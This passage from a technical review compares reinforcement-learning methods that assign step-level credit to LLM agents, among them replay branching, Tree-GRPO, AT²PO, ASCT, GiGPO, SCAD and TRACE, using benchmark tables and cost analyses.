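The result depends on cheap replay. Li and colleagues multiplied the cost of saving, restoring and playing the branches by two and by four, and kept the budget at 48 H100-hours. More expensive branches left time for fewer episodes:

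| Replay cost | Episodes completed | Success | Lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured cost | about 6,000 | 36.2% | +2.8 |
| Twice the cost | about 4,312 | 34.8% | +1.4 |
| Four times the cost | about 2,760 | 33.2% | −0.2 |

The advantage disappears between two and four times the measured cost. Linear interpolation between the last two results gives a break-even point of about 3.75 times that cost, but with one run per row, it could easily be anywhere in that range.

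This margin isn't large. The experiment used light sandboxes without full containers, and an environment that needs a whole virtual machine, a large database or a slow test suite may well take four times as long to branch. The multiplier also applies to the continuations, so longer branches use up the margin in the same way. The margin might be larger in an environment where ordinary steps are slow, because GRPO's own episodes would also take longer, but the experiment kept the time for ordinary steps fixed.

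Unreliable replay was less damaging than resource-intensive replay in the tested range. When Li and colleagues replaced the outputs of 5% or 10% of the replayed steps with outputs from other runs, success fell from 36.2% to 35.6% and 34.8%, respectively, both still above GRPO. This noise mostly added variance, whereas an incomplete snapshot causes systematic error.

Sharing draws between the continuations could make each branch more informative for almost no extra computation. TWICE does this on short search tasks, but Li and colleagues did not try it.

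### Trees under a fixed token budget

Unlike the replay method, tree methods train on every branch, so the tokens they generate to estimate credit are also used for training. This makes the extra tokens easier to justify.

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces Tree-GRPO, which starts with M ordinary episodes, picks N random steps in each and plays one continuation from each step. A continuation is half an episode long on average, so the method gets M(1 + N) complete episodes by playing the equivalent of M(1 + N/2). With M = 2 and N = 2, it gets six episodes by playing the equivalent of four.

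It scores each ending twice, once against the other endings in its tree and once against the endings from all trees, and adds the two scores. The within-tree scores sum to zero, so they roughly cancel on text that all the tree's endings share, leaving credit for the places where the endings differ.

Ji and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B as a search agent with four different budgets. These are its average scores on questions that need several searches:

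| Budget per question, in episodes | GRPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| 8 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 37.3 |

Tree-GRPO with a budget of four did better than GRPO with sixteen. Its lead was largest at the smallest budget, where GRPO has only two episodes to compare and often learns nothing from them. At budgets of eight and sixteen, the table shows the best of two or three tree shapes, which slightly inflates Tree-GRPO's results. On questions that need one search, Tree-GRPO's lead shrank from 3.2 points at the smallest budget to 0.5 at the largest.

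One experiment separates the effect of the extra episodes from that of the step credit. With a budget of four, growing trees but scoring their endings only by comparison across all the trees gave 33.8, two points more than GRPO. Adding comparisons within each tree gained another three points. With a budget of eight, the gains were again two and three points. Training only on the comparisons within each tree collapsed when each tree had three endings.

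The gains also varied between models. At a budget of four, Tree-GRPO led by 5.0 points with the 3-billion-parameter model, 1.4 with 7 billion and 3.5 with 14 billion. Ji and colleagues also trained agents with a real web search service, where they could branch without snapshots because a search doesn't change anything another branch depends on. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the 14-billion-parameter agent rose from 16.4 to 21.0. On BrowseComp, whose questions can take dozens of web interactions, both methods stayed below 3. Ji and colleagues attribute the low scores to a lack of suitably difficult training data.

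Zong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AT²PO*, found much less benefit from the tree itself. Their method starts with ten episodes and twice adds six branches at uncertain turns. This gives 22 endings for roughly the price of the 16 ordinary episodes that GRPO received. They added the parts one at a time with Qwen3-4B:

| Method | Average score, several searches |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.0 |
| Random tree, GRPO's loss | 45.4 |
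| Random tree, turn-level loss | 47.8 |
| Branches at uncertain turns | 48.3 |
| Credit for each turn | 48.8 |

The random tree alone was slightly worse than GRPO. The largest gain came from the turn-level loss, which limits how far each update can change the probability of a whole turn instead of a single token. This loss doesn't require branching, but the ablation doesn't test it on ordinary episodes. Choosing the branch points and assigning credit to turns added about half a point each. Both of these gains are small, especially since Zong and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest average score.

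In their own run, Tree-GRPO scored 39.8 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 44.5 for GRPO, and was unstable with the newer Qwen3 models. Ji and colleagues, however, found a small advantage for Tree-GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B. The two groups used different budgets and settings, so tree training seems sensitive to details that neither comparison isolates.

Zong and colleagues got their best score, 48.8, by giving each turn its estimated value relative to the group's average outcome. Surprisingly, the score fell to 45.8 when they subtracted the parent turn's value instead, which is the natural estimate of an advantage. With only a few endings below each turn, the difference between two estimates is probably too noisy to use alone. This would also explain why Tree-GRPO collapsed without its comparison across trees, and why TWICE did worse without the GRPO score.

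Equal token budgets don't guarantee equal training times. AT²PO has to finish each round of episodes before it can choose where to branch next, so processors may sit idle while the slowest episodes finish. Zong and colleagues acknowledge this overhead. Neither tree comparison includes an equal-time test like the one for Counterfactual Rollout Replay.

### When twelve trials don't cost twelve runs

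Counting trials can be as misleading as counting tokens. *ASCT* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that builds a search procedure by choosing from short menus. The agent picks one of three ways to phrase the query and one of five retrievers, and decides how many passages to keep and whether to search again, among other choices.

Because the menus are short, ASCT can try every action at least once in the twelve trials it runs to the end from each state the agent visits. It averages each action's results to get Q̂, then subtracts the average of the Q̂ values, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each action. The 2015 vine procedure uses the same weighting.

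Li, Yang and colleagues compared ASCT with a version of VinePPO that also ran twelve trials per state. The *logical* cost, the number of trials, was equal. The *physical* cost, meaning the work left after reusing stored results, was not. If two trials begin with the same query and retriever, for example, the system runs that search only once. These are the extra tokens that each method used, in millions:

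| | VinePPO | ASCT |
|---|---|---|
| Running the search procedures | 137 | 193 |
| Choosing actions in the trials | 251 | 0 |
| Total | 388 | 193 |

ASCT used half as many tokens as VinePPO because it chose the later actions with a simple search rule instead of the language model. The saving did not come from sharing more work between trials, and running the procedures took more tokens than in VinePPO. Because the search rule chooses the later actions, ASCT estimates what happens when that rule continues the episode, rather than the agent itself as in VinePPO. Its credit can therefore be biased if the rule and the agent would behave differently.

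Despite the bias, ASCT scored 0.619, compared with 0.594 for VinePPO and 0.565 for PPO using only the final outcome. The score was answer accuracy minus a penalty for the length of the search procedure. A version of ASCT that divided its trials evenly between the actions scored 0.615, so allocating them more cleverly made little difference.

Li, Yang and colleagues also calculated when the benefits of ASCT would outweigh its extra training. They treated 10,000 tokens as equal in value to one point of score, the difference between a completely wrong and a completely right answer. On that assumption, ASCT has to answer about 360,000 questions after training before it overtakes ordinary PPO. Halving the value assigned to each token would halve that number. A widely used system could reach it quickly, but a research prototype might never do so.

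The method wouldn't transfer easily to an agent that writes its own commands, because no one can list all the possible commands. The method's episodes are also short, with at most three rounds of searching.

### Comparing states that repeat

When a group of agents attempts the same task, several of them may reach the same situation and then act differently, which creates branches without extra rollouts or snapshots. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares the results of these branches. For example, if three agents stand in front of the same closed cabinet and only the two that open it succeed, opening it gets positive credit.

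Zhao and colleagues ran GiGPO and Tree-GRPO on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks. The table gives each method's best success rate and, in brackets, the billions of tokens used to reach it:

| Model size | GRPO | GiGPO | Tree-GRPO | TriGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 72.8% (0.41) | 86.7% (0.40) | 86.7% (0.58) | 88.3% (0.35) |
| 3 billion | 72.9% (0.40) | 87.6% (0.36) | 77.3% (0.50) | 93.8% (0.34) |
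| 7 billion | 77.6% (0.38) | 90.8% (0.27) | 77.3% (0.49) | 93.8% (0.32) |

GiGPO tied with random branching on the smallest model and beat it by more than ten points on the other two, using fewer tokens each time. TriGRPO did better still, but it also imitates successful actions. Random branching seems to be a poor use of tokens in this environment, because the agents already create many of the needed comparisons without it.

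In long searches, by contrast, states rarely repeat. Tao and colleagues trained search agents that could make up to 60 tool calls. Averaged over four benchmarks, GiGPO scored 26.5 with a 4-billion-parameter model and 29.7 with a 30-billion-parameter one, while GRPO scored 29.5 and 32.5. GiGPO can replace branching where states recur, but it did worse than GRPO on these searches.

### Prefix trees from finished episodes

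*SCAD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes repeated states more common by comparing episodes more coarsely. Its agent has a planner that hands out subtasks and receives a short report on each. The method groups subtasks and reports that mean nearly the same thing, so two episodes whose subtasks and reports have matched so far count as having the same prefix, even if the text of their searches differs.

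The outcomes of eight finished episodes form a tree over these prefixes. Suppose three of the eight pass. Three episodes reach the same prefix, where two choose subtask A and pass and one chooses subtask B and fails. The average outcome at this prefix is 2/3, but it rests on only three episodes. SCAD therefore pulls it toward the average for the whole question, 3/8, as if two more episodes with that average had passed through:

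V = (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 3/8) / 5 = 0.55

Before rescaling, A gets a credit of 1 − 0.55 = +0.45, and B gets −0.55.

Only 23.5% of planning decisions occurred at a prefix where the episodes had made different choices. The other decisions had no alternative for comparison, but a branching method could have created one. The matching may also group reports that differ in an important detail, whereas restoring a snapshot reproduces the prefix exactly.

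Wu and colleagues report an average of 46.1% on eleven sets of text questions, compared with 40.8% for Tree-GRPO. Most of that lead came from training with a stronger teacher model, which added 3.9 points. Adding the tree then raised accuracy by 1.2 points on text tasks and 1.6 on tasks with images. In a separate test, increasing the planner's ordinary credit by about the same amount helped much less than the tree did, so the tree's comparisons themselves seem to be useful. The tree's gain is similar in size to the gain from within-tree choices in AT²PO, and it required no extra rollouts.

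### Measuring progress toward a known answer

TRACE, the method of Tao and colleagues, doesn't compare episodes at all for its step credit. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes how likely it would be to write the correct answer next. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the remaining gap is d = 0.1 − ℓ. The credit of a tool call is

log(d before / d after)

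so halving the gap always earns the same credit.

In the failed museum episode, the correct answer is Bellhaven. Suppose its average log-probability is −5 at the start, −4 after the agent finds Mara Lin, −0.5 after it searches for her birthplace, and −2 after it opens the passage about the namesake. The gaps are then 5.1, 4.1, 0.6 and 2.1, and the three tool calls receive credits of +0.22, +1.92 and −1.25. All three credits have the same signs as the true advantages, although the episode failed. Because a search may only find a link that the agent opens later, TRACE averages each call's credit with those of the next two calls. It then adds a small multiple of this average to the GRPO score.

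On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents, TRACE raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's score from GRPO's 30.0 to 35.6, and the 30-billion-parameter agent's from 36.4 to 42.6. The extra computation is small because the frozen model only reads finished episodes. But when Tao and colleagues overemphasized the credit by spreading it over too many later calls, the smaller agent's score fell to 28.9, below GRPO's. Each ablation result comes from a single training run.

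The likelihood of the answer is only a proxy for the agent's chance of success. A page can make "Bellhaven" more likely by mentioning it for an unrelated reason, and a search that rules out a wrong person may receive no credit. TRACE also needs a short answer known in advance, which suits research questions but not bug fixes, since a bug usually has many acceptable patches.

Tao and colleagues didn't include a branching method in their comparison, so it's unclear whether branching would do better on long searches. For questions with short known answers, TRACE is the obvious method to try first because it requires neither snapshots nor continuations.

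For software tasks, Li and colleagues compared branching with SWE-TRACE, an unrelated method in which a model scores each step against a rubric. With 24,000 episodes each, GRPO reached 36.4%, SWE-TRACE 39.1%, and the replay method 41.7%. SWE-TRACE took 45 more H100-hours than GRPO, while replay took 133 more, so the rubric gave about half the gain for a third of the extra time. Combining SWE-TRACE with replay gave 44.9%, which suggests that the rubric and the branches provide partly different information. A developer who has the resources for snapshots may be able to use both.

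### Research at AI companies

Several of these methods come from companies that train their own models. Researchers at Alibaba helped develop Tree-GRPO and TriGRPO, researchers at Tencent developed AT²PO, and researchers at Microsoft helped develop TRACE. Their experiments used open models with at most 30 billion parameters, and at most 14 billion for the branching methods. These companies are therefore studying step credit, but the experiments don't show whether they use it to train their largest agents.
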